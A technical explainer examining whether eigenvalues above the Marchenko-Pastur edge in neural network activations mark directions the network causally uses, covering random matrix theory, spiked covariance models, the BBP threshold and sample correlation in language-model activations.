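# Do spectral outliers in neural activations identify the directions a network causally uses?

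## What does it mean to say that a spectral outlier is a direction the network uses?

A neural network passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer. These numbers vary from input to input, far more along some directions than others. A spectral outlier is a direction along which they vary more than pure noise would. The usual cutoff, from random matrix theory, is the Marchenko-Pastur edge, the largest variance that independent noise should show along any direction in a sample of a given size.

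Some researchers think the directions whose variance is above that edge are the ones a network computes with. *RMT-KD* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for shrinking networks that keeps these directions and discards the rest, on the grounds that variances above the edge "identify informative causal directions". *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same method in the same terms. If the idea were right, anyone could list a model's important internal variables from statistics alone, without knowing what to look for. That would help greatly in auditing a model whose inner workings nobody understands.

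### Activations and their principal components

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the most studied vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly. One could therefore rotate the whole space, and every layer's weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. No single coordinate is special, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector of length one, and an activation's value along it is the dot product of the two.

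The activation covariance C is a square matrix that records how each pair of activation coordinates varies together across many tokens, once the average activation is subtracted. The variance along a direction v is vᵀCv. Multiplying certain directions by C changes only their length: Cv = λv. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, also called its principal components (PCs), and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. If two-dimensional activations form a tilted oval cloud, PC1, the component with the largest eigenvalue, is the oval's long axis, and PC2 is the short one. A 768-dimensional space has 768 components, all at right angles, and the activations' values along any two of them are uncorrelated. The full set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, which gives spectral outliers their name.

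Principal components are at right angles to each other because the method requires it, and these angles need not match anything in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the properties a network represents tend to be correlated or overlapping, which principal components cannot be.

Real spectra can be extremely lopsided. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the shares of variance in Pythia-160M, a small open language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. An even spread would give each component 0.13% of the variance. At layer 4, PC1 held 93.28% and PC2 held 0.74%. In three untrained copies of the model with random weights, PC1 held between 3.8% and 4.6% at that layer. Most of PC1's dominance therefore comes from training, though PC1 held about thirty times an even share in the untrained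 copies too.

### How much a direction varies and how much the output depends on it

The matrix C contains no information about what later layers do with an activation. Measuring that requires the direction's sensitivity, which is how much the output changes per unit of change along the direction. The two quantities are easiest to compare when the output is a single number y = w·x, where x is the activation and w is a fixed vector called a linear readout. The sensitivity to a direction v is the dot product w·v, called the gain.

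Suppose we remove the variation along an eigenvector v by setting every activation's value along v to the average value, and leave everything else alone. If an activation's value was a units away from the average, the output moves by a(w·v). The mean of a² over the dataset is the eigenvalue λ, so the mean squared change in the output is

λ(w·v)²

Suppose one direction has variance 100 and gain 0.01, and another has variance 1 and gain 1. Removing the variation along the first changes the output by a mean square of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, while removing it along the second changes the output by 1 × 1² = 1. If the noise edge for this layer were 4, only the first direction would count as an outlier, even though its effect is a hundredth of the second's.

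Because the components are uncorrelated, these effects also add up, and the sum of λ(w·v)² over all components is the total variance of the output. Each component thus has a well-defined share of the output's variance, which can differ greatly from its share of the activations' variance. A ranking by variance puts two components in the wrong order only if the lower-variance one has a large enough gain to make up for the difference. In Pythia-160M at layer 4, PC1 has about 126 times the variance of PC2, so for a linear readout, PC2 would matter more than PC1 only if its gain were more than √126, or about 11, times as large. Whether the gains in a given network differ by enough has to be measured.

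Variance alone cannot settle whether the network uses v, even in principle. Suppose we edit a network so that everything written along v is ten times as large and everything that reads from v has a tenth of the gain. The eigenvalue rises a hundredfold and the squared gain falls by the same factor, so a linear readout gives the same output. (Real transformers also rescale activations between layers, which complicates this edit.) Yet v could be an outlier in one version and indistinguishable from noise in the other. Any reliable link between outliers and use must therefore come from how training happens to pair variance with gain.

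*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a related result about individual units. It scores each unit by the harm done when the unit's output is replaced with its mean. Under the theorem's conditions, this score equals the unit's variance times a constant, α/2, where α describes how sharply the loss curves. Ranking units by variance then gives the same order as ranking them by effect. The proof assumes that α is the same for every unit in the layer, meaning that the loss is equally sensitive to all of them.

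Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, gives the general relation as importance = variance × sensitivity, and notes that principal component analysis captures only the variance. Salfati added small amounts of noise along the principal components of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that sensitivity was roughly equal across all 768 dimensions, while variance was highly concentrated. Salfati concludes from this that importance is spread broadly, but under the paper's own formula, roughly equal sensitivity would make importance about as concentrated as variance. If sensitivity were uniform, ranking directions by variance would be correct, so the paper's other experiments have to support the claim in its title.

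In a real network, the output is a nonlinear function of the activation, so its sensitivity along a direction varies from input to input. The standard tool for measuring this sensitivity is the Jacobian J, a matrix computed at one input that gives the rate at which each output changes with each coordinate of the activation. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) calls a direction v causally inert at an input if Jv = 0. To estimate how many directions matter at a layer, it averages JᵀJ over many inputs and computes an effective rank, which weights directions by how strongly they affect the output rather than excluding only those with exactly zero effect. Neither J nor the covariance of the activations is defined in terms of the other, so a direction could count as active even if the activations hardly ever move along it.

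Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, multiplies the matrix of centred activations by the Jacobians from many inputs and keeps the strongest resulting directions, which must be both active and relevant to the task. However, the Jacobian describes only small changes. Removing all the variation along a component that holds 93% of the variance is a very large change, for which λ(w·v)² is at best an approximation.

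A large model can be much more sensitive to a small part of an activation vector than to the rest of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that splits the residual-stream vector for a concept into two parts. The first part combines a few directions chosen because they affect which words the model produces, now or later, and it holds a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The second part is the remainder. The experimenters scaled both parts to the same size and used each to swap one concept for another just before the model named an item from a category, such as a sport. Swaps using the first part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Since the sizes were equal, the gap reflects sensitivity. We can't tell from this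 experiment whether the chosen directions are spectral outliers, because the variance percentages describe single concept vectors rather than the spectrum of activations over a dataset.

### Three claims in one sentence

A network causally uses a direction if changing the activation along it, with the rest held fixed, changes the output in the way claimed. Researchers test this by ablation, which removes the activation's variation along the direction, or by steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) on six levels. The lowest is that the activations contain some information about the feature. The next is that a decoder of a stated kind can recover it accurately. The fifth is the first to require that intervening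 on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. An eigenvalue above the noise edge does not establish even the lowest level, because it does not identify which property, if any, the direction encodes.

The statement that spectral outliers are the directions a network uses contains three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Every outlier is causal.
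- Every causal direction is an outlier.
- Larger outliers matter more than smaller ones.

One outlier whose removal doesn't change the relevant behaviour is enough to refute the claim that every outlier is causal. The converse, that every causal direction is an outlier, is false if removing some direction below the edge changes that behaviour. Even if the outliers were exactly the causal directions, the order of their eigenvalues might be unrelated to the order of their effects.

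Which claim one needs depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to shrink a network by deleting everything below the edge, as Ettori and colleagues do, needs every causal direction to be an outlier. Outliers that the network doesn't use do little harm in this case, since keeping them only wastes space. They are a serious problem for someone who wants to read off a model's internal variables, because each one would be mistaken for a variable.

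The claim about size appears most openly in *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025), a defence against manipulated images for models that process both pictures and text. It labels the eigenvalues of highest magnitude "causal", on the premise that these influence the output most. It does not treat every outlier as causal, because it first scores the outliers for stability and sets some aside as spurious.

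### Three matrices with a spectrum

The literature applies the vocabulary of spectra and outliers to at least three kinds of matrix.

| Matrix | What goes into it | What a large value in its spectrum means |
|---|---|---|
| Activation covariance | Activations over a dataset | Activations vary a lot along the direction |
| Weight matrix | One layer's learned parameters, no data | The layer amplifies its input along the direction |
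| Unembedding covariance | One vector for each token in the vocabulary | Word scores respond strongly to the final activation along the direction |

Only the activation covariance gives the λ in λ(w·v)². The other two are closer to measures of gain, so an outlier in either of them means something different.

For weight matrices, researchers use singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along particular directions. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the term "spectral outliers" for squared singular values above a Marchenko-Pastur edge. Here the noise is randomness in the weights, not in which inputs were sampled. The paper calls its threshold "only approximate" because trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices.

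*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared weight spectra with activation spectra in three language models. In one BERT weight matrix, the singular vectors outside the noise band overlapped strongly with eigenvectors of the activation covariance, with dot products above 0.5 in a space of 768 dimensions. In Pythia's attention-output matrix, the singular values stayed inside the band and the overlap was negligible. Even a strong overlap doesn't show that a weight outlier matches an activation outlier, because the measure takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, whatever their variance.

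The unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has one row per token, and the token's score is the dot product of that row with the activation. Moving the activation one unit along a direction v therefore changes each token's score by the dot product of its row with v. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, average the squares of these changes over the vocabulary, add a small constant for numerical stability, and call the result the unembedding covariance. They took directions for word-level concepts from the activations of 17 language models. In 13 of them, these directions leaned further towards the low-variance end of the unembedding's spectrum than random directions did. In four models, they also built directions for the same kind of concept from differences between rows of the unembedding, and these leaned towards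 the high-variance end.

"Low variance" here means that the rows of the unembedding differ little along a direction. Activations may still vary a great deal along it, so the result from the activations does not prove that concepts lie outside the activation outliers. Acharya and colleagues say they did not examine the spectrum of the activation covariance.

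## What does the Marchenko-Pastur edge separate from what?

Suppose a layer produced only noise, so that for every token, each of its 768 coordinates was an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The true variance would be 1 in every direction, but the covariance matrix computed from 7,680 of these activations would have eigenvalues ranging from about 0.47 to about 1.73. The top of this range is the Marchenko-Pastur edge, the cutoff for calling an eigenvalue an outlier.

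### Why pure noise has unequal eigenvalues

The population covariance describes the process that generates the data, and the sample covariance estimates it from a finite number of observations. For the noise above, the population covariance has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each off-diagonal entry of the sample covariance is an average of 7,680 products of unrelated numbers, so it typically differs from zero by 1/√7,680, or about 0.011.

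Each of these errors is tiny, but every row of the matrix contains 767 of them. The mean of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries divided by the number of dimensions. The diagonal contributes about 1 to this mean, and the off-diagonal entries contribute 767/7,680, or about 0.1. Since the eigenvalues average 1, their variance is about 0.1 and their standard deviation about 0.32.

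In general, the variance of the noise eigenvalues is close to the aspect ratio γ, the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. With ten times as many samples and dimensions, each entry of the matrix would be more accurate, but the eigenvalues would spread just as widely.

The top eigenvalue is so high because of selection. Along a direction chosen before looking at the data, the sample variance would be 1, give or take 0.016. But PC1 is chosen from all the directions in a 768-dimensional space to maximize variance in this particular sample, so its variance of 1.73 is a form of overfitting. In a fresh sample, the variance along the same direction would be close to 1.

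### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the exact shape of this spread in 1967. They let the number of dimensions and the number of samples grow together, with their ratio approaching γ. If the noise has variance σ² along every direction, the histogram of sample eigenvalues settles on the density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ), with λ± = σ²(1 ± √γ)²

between λ₋ and λ₊, and is empty outside that range, apart from a pile of zeros when γ is above 1. (With fewer samples than dimensions, the data cannot vary in every direction, so a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero.) With a hundred samples per dimension, the upper edge is 1.21 times the noise variance. With one sample per dimension it is 4 times the noise variance, and Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural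 Networks*, warn that noise eigenvectors can then mask true principal components.

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the histogram of eigenvalues, so it does not rule out a few above the edge λ₊, since a handful out of thousands would not change the histogram's shape. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) cites the theorem that, for pure noise, the largest eigenvalue converges to λ₊. The edge can therefore be used as a cutoff, because in the limit pure noise produces no stray eigenvalues above it.

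In a finite sample, the largest noise eigenvalue lands slightly above or below the edge. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, set out how large these deviations are. With n samples, one divides the distance from the edge by

σ²(1+√γ)^(4/3) γ^(−1/6) n^(−2/3)

and the result follows a fixed bell-like curve, the Tracy-Widom distribution. In the example, the divisor is about 0.005. Standard values of the distribution then imply that roughly one pure-noise sample in six has an eigenvalue above the edge of 1.73, while only one in twenty has an eigenvalue above 1.738. A careful test therefore adds a small margin to the edge.

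Other fields used these tools long before interpretability researchers. In finance, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues applied random matrix theory to the correlations between stock prices in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, and raised "serious doubts on the blind use" of correlation matrices in risk management. Geneticists, following *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006), test whether a principal component of genetic data reflects real differences between populations. The Tracy-Widom test became widely used in that field, but Limpiti, Intarapanich and colleagues (2011), in *Study of large and highly stratified population datasets*, complained that nobody had adequately investigated its false positive rate in large, complex datasets.

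Neuroscientists look for cell assemblies, groups of neurons that fire together. Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, developed a method for detecting them using principal components. *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains mediate distinct cortical–hippocampal reactivation patterns* takes the number of assemblies to be the number of eigenvalues above (1+√(n/B))², where n is the number of recorded neurons and B the number of 20-millisecond time bins. This is the Marchenko-Pastur edge with neurons as dimensions and time bins as samples.

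### When a real direction stands out

The edge describes data with no structure at all. To learn what a real direction looks like in a sample, statisticians use the spiked model, which Iain Johnstone proposed. In its simplest form the population covariance is

Σ = σ²(I + θuuᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and u is a direction. The true variance is σ²(1+θ) along u and σ² along every direction at right angles to it. The direction u is the spike, and θ is its strength relative to the noise.

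One might expect any positive θ to produce an outlier, perhaps a faint one. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved that this is wrong. For large matrices, the top eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if

θ > √γ

This is the BBP threshold, after their initials. Above it, the outlier sits near

σ²(1+θ)(1+γ/θ)

Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue converges to the edge, as it would without the spike. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data, and they conjectured that the threshold is the same for real data. Baik and Silverstein proved that the same threshold and outlier position hold for real and complex data, Gaussian or not, provided the fourth moments are finite.

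The eigenvector goes through a transition at the same point. Let v be the top eigenvector of the sample covariance. The squared cosine of the angle between v and u, which is (v·u)², measures how well v recovers the true direction. It approaches

(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ)

above the threshold and zero at or below it. Debashis Paul obtained this result in 2007 for Gaussian data. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, restate it with weaker assumptions, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, derive the same formula from a more general theory.

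In the example with 768 dimensions and 7,680 samples, γ is 0.1, so a spike needs a strength of more than √0.1, or about 0.316. With σ² = 1, the formulas give the following values:

| Spike strength θ | True variance along u | Top sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.73 (the edge) | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.20 | 0.82 |
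| 5 | 6 | 6.12 | 0.98 |

A spike with θ = 0.5 gives an outlier near 1.8. Its position should vary by only about 0.02 between samples of Gaussian data, by the variance formula in Johnstone and Yang, so it would normally be clear of the edge. Yet the squared cosine between PC1 and u is only 0.5, so PC1 points 45 degrees away from the direction that produced it. The eigenvalue is also inflated, from the true 1.5 to 1.8.

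These are known hazards of principal component analysis in high dimensions. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses Johnstone and Paul's names for them: eigenvalue spreading, eigenvalue bias and eigenvector inconsistency. It describes the last as perhaps the least recognized.

The formulas are exact only in the limit of infinite size, but they also work well on finite matrices. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions with two spikes whose true variances were 3 and 4. The theory predicted outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data made only of the values −1 and 1 gave 3.76 and 4.67. With 200 Gaussian samples in 100 dimensions, the outliers were at 3.55 and 4.66.

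### Where the threshold comes from

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché wrote of the critical value that they "do not have an intuitive reason yet". Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi later supplied a short argument. Take σ² = 1 and call the eigenvalues of the pure-noise sample covariance t₁, t₂ and so on. Adding a spike of strength θ creates an eigenvalue at a point z outside the bulk only if

average of tₖ/(z − tₖ) = 1/θ

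Strictly, this is a weighted average, with weights that depend on how closely u aligns with each noise eigenvector. In high dimensions, u does not align especially closely with any of them, so the weights are nearly equal.

As z moves up from the edge of the bulk, every term on the left shrinks, so the left side is largest at the edge, where it equals 1/√γ. If 1/θ is larger than this, no z outside the bulk solves the equation, and there is no outlier. In the example, the left side is at most 3.16, so a spike with θ = 0.2 produces no outlier, because 1/θ is 5. If θ is 0.5 instead, 1/θ is 2, which the left side equals at z = 1.8, so there is an outlier there.

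### What falling below the threshold does not mean

A spike with θ = 0.2 produces no outlier with 7,680 samples, but the data still contain strong evidence of it. Someone who already knew u could measure the sample variance along it and get about 1.2. Along a direction fixed in advance, noise alone would give 1 with a standard error of 0.016, so the excess is about twelve standard errors. The only difficulty is finding u among all the other directions. The later layers of a neural network have fixed weights, so a layer that reads from u can do so without estimating u from a covariance matrix.

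The threshold also depends on how much data the researcher collects. Rearranging θ > √γ shows that the number of samples must exceed the number of dimensions divided by θ². In 768 dimensions, that is 3,072 samples for θ = 0.5 and 19,200 for θ = 0.2. The same direction, with θ = 0.2, would lie in the bulk at 7,680 samples and be an outlier at 30,000. With enough samples, almost any departure from equal variance becomes detectable.

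Some methods can also detect u with fewer samples than ordinary principal component analysis needs. Cocco and colleagues discuss a case in which the analyst knows that all the coordinates of u are positive or zero. Searching only among such directions takes half as many samples, so 9,600 would be enough for θ = 0.2.

Directions with unusually low variance can also fall outside the bulk. Baik and Silverstein show that when γ is below 1, a direction whose true variance is less than σ²(1−√γ) produces an eigenvalue below the lower edge. In the 768-dimensional example, that threshold is 0.68. Such a direction departs from noise as much as a large outlier does, because something holds the activations nearly constant along it. A method that keeps only directions with eigenvalues above the upper edge discards it.

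Low variance can be informative, as Cocco and colleagues found when they analyzed how amino acids at different positions vary together across a family of related proteins. Two of the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues each concentrated on a pair of positions that touch in the folded protein and are joined by a chemical bridge. The smallest and largest eigenvalues contributed most to their statistical model's fit to the data.

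### A common misstatement of the threshold

The condition for an outlier can refer to the spike strength, to the true variance or to the sample eigenvalue, and each has its own critical value:

| Quantity | Must exceed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spike strength θ, relative to σ² | √γ | 0.32 |
| True variance along u | σ²(1+√γ) | 1.32 |
| Sample eigenvalue | σ²(1+√γ)² | 1.73 |

Several recent machine-learning papers mix these up. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for detecting language models' false statements from their activation spectra, writes the population covariance as σ²I plus terms of the form θuuᵀ. The correct condition is then θ > σ²√γ, but the paper gives θ > σ²(1+√γ) and says this is equivalent to a population eigenvalue above the bulk edge σ²(1+√γ)². The paper's two conditions are not equivalent, and both are too strict. In the example,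 the first requires a true variance of 2.32 and the second requires 1.73, when 1.32 is enough. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* repeats the first condition.

The mistake probably comes from notation. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché state their threshold for the population eigenvalue, which must exceed 1 + √γ when σ² = 1. Applying that threshold to θ counts the noise variance twice. *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026), a mathematical study of how averaging the vectors of several tokens affects signal recovery, contains a similar mistake in a passage that requires the spike to exceed the bulk edge. Its theorems use a different, correct critical value.

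The slip doesn't affect a method that only compares sample eigenvalues with the sample edge, since that comparison is correct, but it changes what can be concluded from a spectrum without outliers. If the noise model holds, the absence of outliers in the example rules out single spikes stronger than about 0.32, whereas the mistaken version would allow spikes four times as strong.

Errors in σ² are more damaging in practice, because the edge is proportional to it and nobody knows the noise level of real activations in advance. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* starts its estimate of σ² from a chosen quantile of the observed eigenvalues. It reports that quantiles around the median gave the best trade-off between the compressed model's size and accuracy, while higher ones removed too much and reduced accuracy. The quantile is therefore partly a tuning setting. In the 768-dimensional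 example, overestimating σ² by 5% would raise the edge from 1.73 to 1.82, and the outlier at 1.8 would be classed as noise.

### Many spikes, unequal samples and small vocabularies

The classical theory assumes that the number of spikes stays fixed while the number of dimensions grows, but a network layer may well have extra variance along a sizable share of its directions. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) analyzes this case for signals of equal strength that occupy a fixed fraction of the dimensions. These signals change the shape of the bulk, so its edges no longer match the Marchenko-Pastur law. If the signals are strong enough, the spectrum splits into two continuous bands, one mostly noise and one mostly signal. Otherwise it stays a single band.

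Splitting also requires stronger signals than the BBP threshold suggests. In the notation used here, and for small r, the critical strength is approximately

√γ + (3/2)√γ (1+√γ)^(2/3) r^(1/3)

The critical strength rises steeply at first because of the cube root. In the example, signals along only 1% of the directions, about eight, would raise it from 0.32 to roughly 0.44. A spectrum with no visible gap can therefore contain a good deal of structure, even when each signal is strong enough that it would stand out alone.

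A second extension concerns the shape of the bulk near its edge, where the Marchenko-Pastur density falls to zero like a square root. This is why the squared cosine rises smoothly from zero as a spike passes the threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the density instead vanishes faster than linearly, the squared cosine jumps from zero to a positive value. This can happen when samples have unequal weights and very few of the weights are close to the maximum. Activations that differ greatly in length from token to token would have a similar effect, since scaling up an activation gives that sample more weight in the covariance.

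In these discontinuous cases, the large-size theory is a poor guide to matrices of realistic size. Bocchi and colleagues found that informative outliers can appear well below the theoretical threshold, and that whether they appear varies strongly between datasets. The outliers below the threshold make detection easier, but the variation means that a researcher could find an outlier in one batch of text and miss it in another, even if the network hasn't changed.

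The finite vocabulary of a language model's inputs adds a further complication. In Seddik's model, every token has a fixed random vector, and each observation is a weighted average of the vectors in a short sequence. Many sequences reuse the same vectors, so the randomness in those vectors does not average out as the number of sequences grows. The bulk then departs from the Marchenko-Pastur shape, and a signal has to pass two thresholds, one set by the vocabulary size and one by the number of sequences.

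Let δ be the number of dimensions divided by the vocabulary size. A signal whose strength relative to the noise is below δ + √δ stays hidden however many sequences one collects. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which would put this threshold at about 0.14. That figure is only illustrative, because the formula applies to a model with two classes of tokens, equally common within each class, and real word frequencies are extremely uneven.

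### What an outlier establishes

If the noise model is right and an eigenvalue lies well above the edge, the true variance along some direction is larger than the noise level. We can find the size of the excess by solving the formula for the outlier's position. With σ² = 1 and an outlier at λ, the excess is the spike strength θ, the larger solution of θ + γ/θ = λ − 1 − γ. For λ = 1.8 and γ = 0.1, this gives θ = 0.5, so the true variance is 1.5 and the eigenvalue of 1.8 overestimates it.

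The direction is less certain than the variance, which affects any test of it by intervention. Ablating PC1 when its squared cosine with u is 0.5 removes only half of the extra variance that u contributes and leaves the other half available to later layers. Finding no change in behavior would then be weak evidence that the network doesn't use u. The problem is smaller for strong outliers, whose eigenvectors are nearly exact.

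The covariance contains no information about later layers, so we can't infer from an outlier's variance or direction what the network does with that direction. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* describes outliers as "structured, task-relevant directions", but the theorem supports only "structured".

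## Do activations satisfy the assumptions behind that edge?

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes a table of random numbers with one row per sample and one column per dimension. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) lists its conditions: the entries are independent, with mean 0, the same variance σ² and a finite fourth moment, which limits how often extreme values occur. Using the edge as a cutoff also requires knowing σ². Subtracting the average activation makes the mean 0, but activations from a language model fit the other conditions badly.

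### Tokens from the same text are not independent

Researchers usually compute the activation covariance from every token in a set of documents. The tokens of one document share a topic and a style, and each activation depends on the tokens before it. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the resulting correlation between activations. They centred each layer's activations and scaled them to an average squared length of 1. The autocorrelation at lag τ is the average dot product between the activation at one position and the activation τ tokens earlier. Independent activations would give 0 at every lag, and identical activations would give 1.

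They ran five open language models (Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) on two collections of English text, WikiText and The Pile. For each layer, they took 500 passages and compared the activation at the last token of each with those at earlier tokens. In every model, deeper layers had higher autocorrelation. It died away within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but levelled off at a positive value across the whole passage in the deepest. A few very large coordinates could have produced this pattern, so they clipped extreme values in the main measurements. The pattern also appeared in Gemma 2 9B without clipping.

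The plateau comes from an offset that all the tokens of a passage share. When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each passage's average activation, the plateau vanished. The remaining autocorrelation grew through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off.

They attribute this to deeper layers representing properties that stay the same for longer, such as the topic. They first tested this explanation on an artificial language whose 32-token sentences come from a tree of hidden variables. Variables higher in the tree govern longer stretches of the sentence. In the third and fourth layers of a transformer trained on this language, autocorrelation fell in steps at the lags where a hidden variable's stretch ended.

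For real text, they used sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. Removing one long-lasting feature from the activations reduced autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and text, compared with less than 1% for a short-lived feature. The long-lasting features were also larger. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, they took up about four times as much of the activation's squared length as the short-lived ones, but that difference is too small to explain why removing a long-lasting feature reduced autocorrelation by 3.0% and removing a short-lived one barely reduced it.

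### How correlation raises the edge

Hisakado and Kaneko (2023), in *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series*, worked out what correlated samples do to the eigenvalues of pure noise. Let dₖ be the correlation between samples k steps apart, and set σ² = 1. The mean of the squared eigenvalues is then

1 + γ(1 + 2Σdₖ²)

instead of 1 + γ. As far as this measure of spread goes, n correlated samples are worth only

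n / (1 + 2Σdₖ²)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. Hisakado and Kaneko confirmed the formula with simulations. They also report eigenvalues for financial data with γ = 1/3, where independent samples would give a mean square of 1.333. For changes in the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars, the measured value was 1.419. Successive changes had a correlation of −0.35, and putting that one correlation into the formula gives 1.415.

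If the correlation shrinks by a constant factor r with each step, the divisor is (1+r²)/(1−r²), which is 1.7 for r = 0.5 and 9.5 for r = 0.9. If the correlation falls as 1/√k or more slowly, the sum grows without limit, and so does the largest noise eigenvalue.

A million tokens in 4,096 dimensions give γ = 0.004 and an edge of 1.13σ². Suppose these tokens come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.22 along every direction. Dividing the token count by about 1 + 999 × 0.22², or 49, leaves roughly 20,000 effective samples. That raises γ to about 0.2 and the edge to 2.1σ².

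Even 2.1σ² is only a guide, because correlation also changes the shape of the bulk. Hisakado and Kaneko found that its upper tail becomes longer. Yao's *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series* (2011) gives an equation for the new shape, and *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples*, by Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław, describes how to compute it when both the dimensions and the samples are correlated. For the example, the exact equation gives an edge near 2.8σ². A researcher who used 1.13σ² would count hundreds of pure-noise directions as outliers. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026), on a similar problem with correlated observations, calls substituting the effective sample size "naive but effective".

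Longer documents would barely help, because with a constant correlation of 0.22, a document of any length provides at most 1/0.22², or about 21, independent samples. Taking one token from each of many documents avoids this limit.

In a real layer, the effective sample size varies by direction. The autocorrelation that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured averages over directions, weighted by variance. A direction that encodes the topic changes more slowly than one that encodes the current word, so the same million tokens contain far fewer independent samples of the topic. Slow directions are therefore the most likely to cross the edge by chance.

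The most extreme case is EigenTrack, a detector of false statements that compares the spectrum of a sliding window of activations with the Marchenko-Pastur law. In the main experiments in the thesis *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, the window held 30 consecutive tokens, which would be few samples for thousands of dimensions even if they were independent. The detector can still be useful. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it gave a false answer a higher risk score than a true one about 89% of the time. But a trained classifier can exploit any regularity in the spectrum, and a change in the correlation between neighbouring tokens would also move the spectrum. The detector's success therefore does not show that spectra close to the law come from noise-like activations, as the thesis proposes.

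### Which part of an activation is noise?

In a recording from brain cells, some of the noise has a physical source, such as the amplifier. A trained network normally has no such noise. It produces the same activations whenever it is given the same text, so all the variation comes from differences between texts. Ettori and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they study are deterministic, but argue that the covariance spectra still consist of a Marchenko-Pastur bulk, which reflects random variation, and a few spikes, which reflect the task.

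This argument conflates two meanings of "noise". One is sampling error, the difference between the covariance measured on the available text and the covariance that unlimited text would give, which shrinks as the data grow. The other is the variance σ² itself, which stays the same however much text one collects. Calling this variance noise assumes that the network does not use it.

That assumption can fail badly, as it does in the artificial language. Each sentence determines all 63 variables in its tree, including the 32 tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted each activation as a sum of vectors, one for the value of each variable. In the last layer, the fit left more than 30% of the variance unexplained at two thirds of the positions, and 67% at one of them. The tokens completely determine the activation, so none of this unexplained variance is random. It depends on combinations of variables,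 which a sum of separate contributions cannot express, so a researcher who knew only those contributions would have mistaken it for noise.

The law also requires this leftover variance to be equal in every direction. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured how evenly variance spreads in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using tokens pooled from 100 prompts. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

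(Σλ)² / (KΣλ²)

where K is the number of eigenvalues. It equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1/K if one direction holds all the variance. Pure noise with ten samples per dimension would give about 0.91. In all eight models, the ratio fell to its lower bound in the middle layers and rose again in the final ones.

This result shows that one or a few directions dominate the middle layers, but the remaining variance could still be evenly spread, because a single huge spike on top of noise with equal variance in every direction would also bring the ratio close to its minimum. Testing the assumption about the bulk would require removing the dominant directions and measuring the ratio again.

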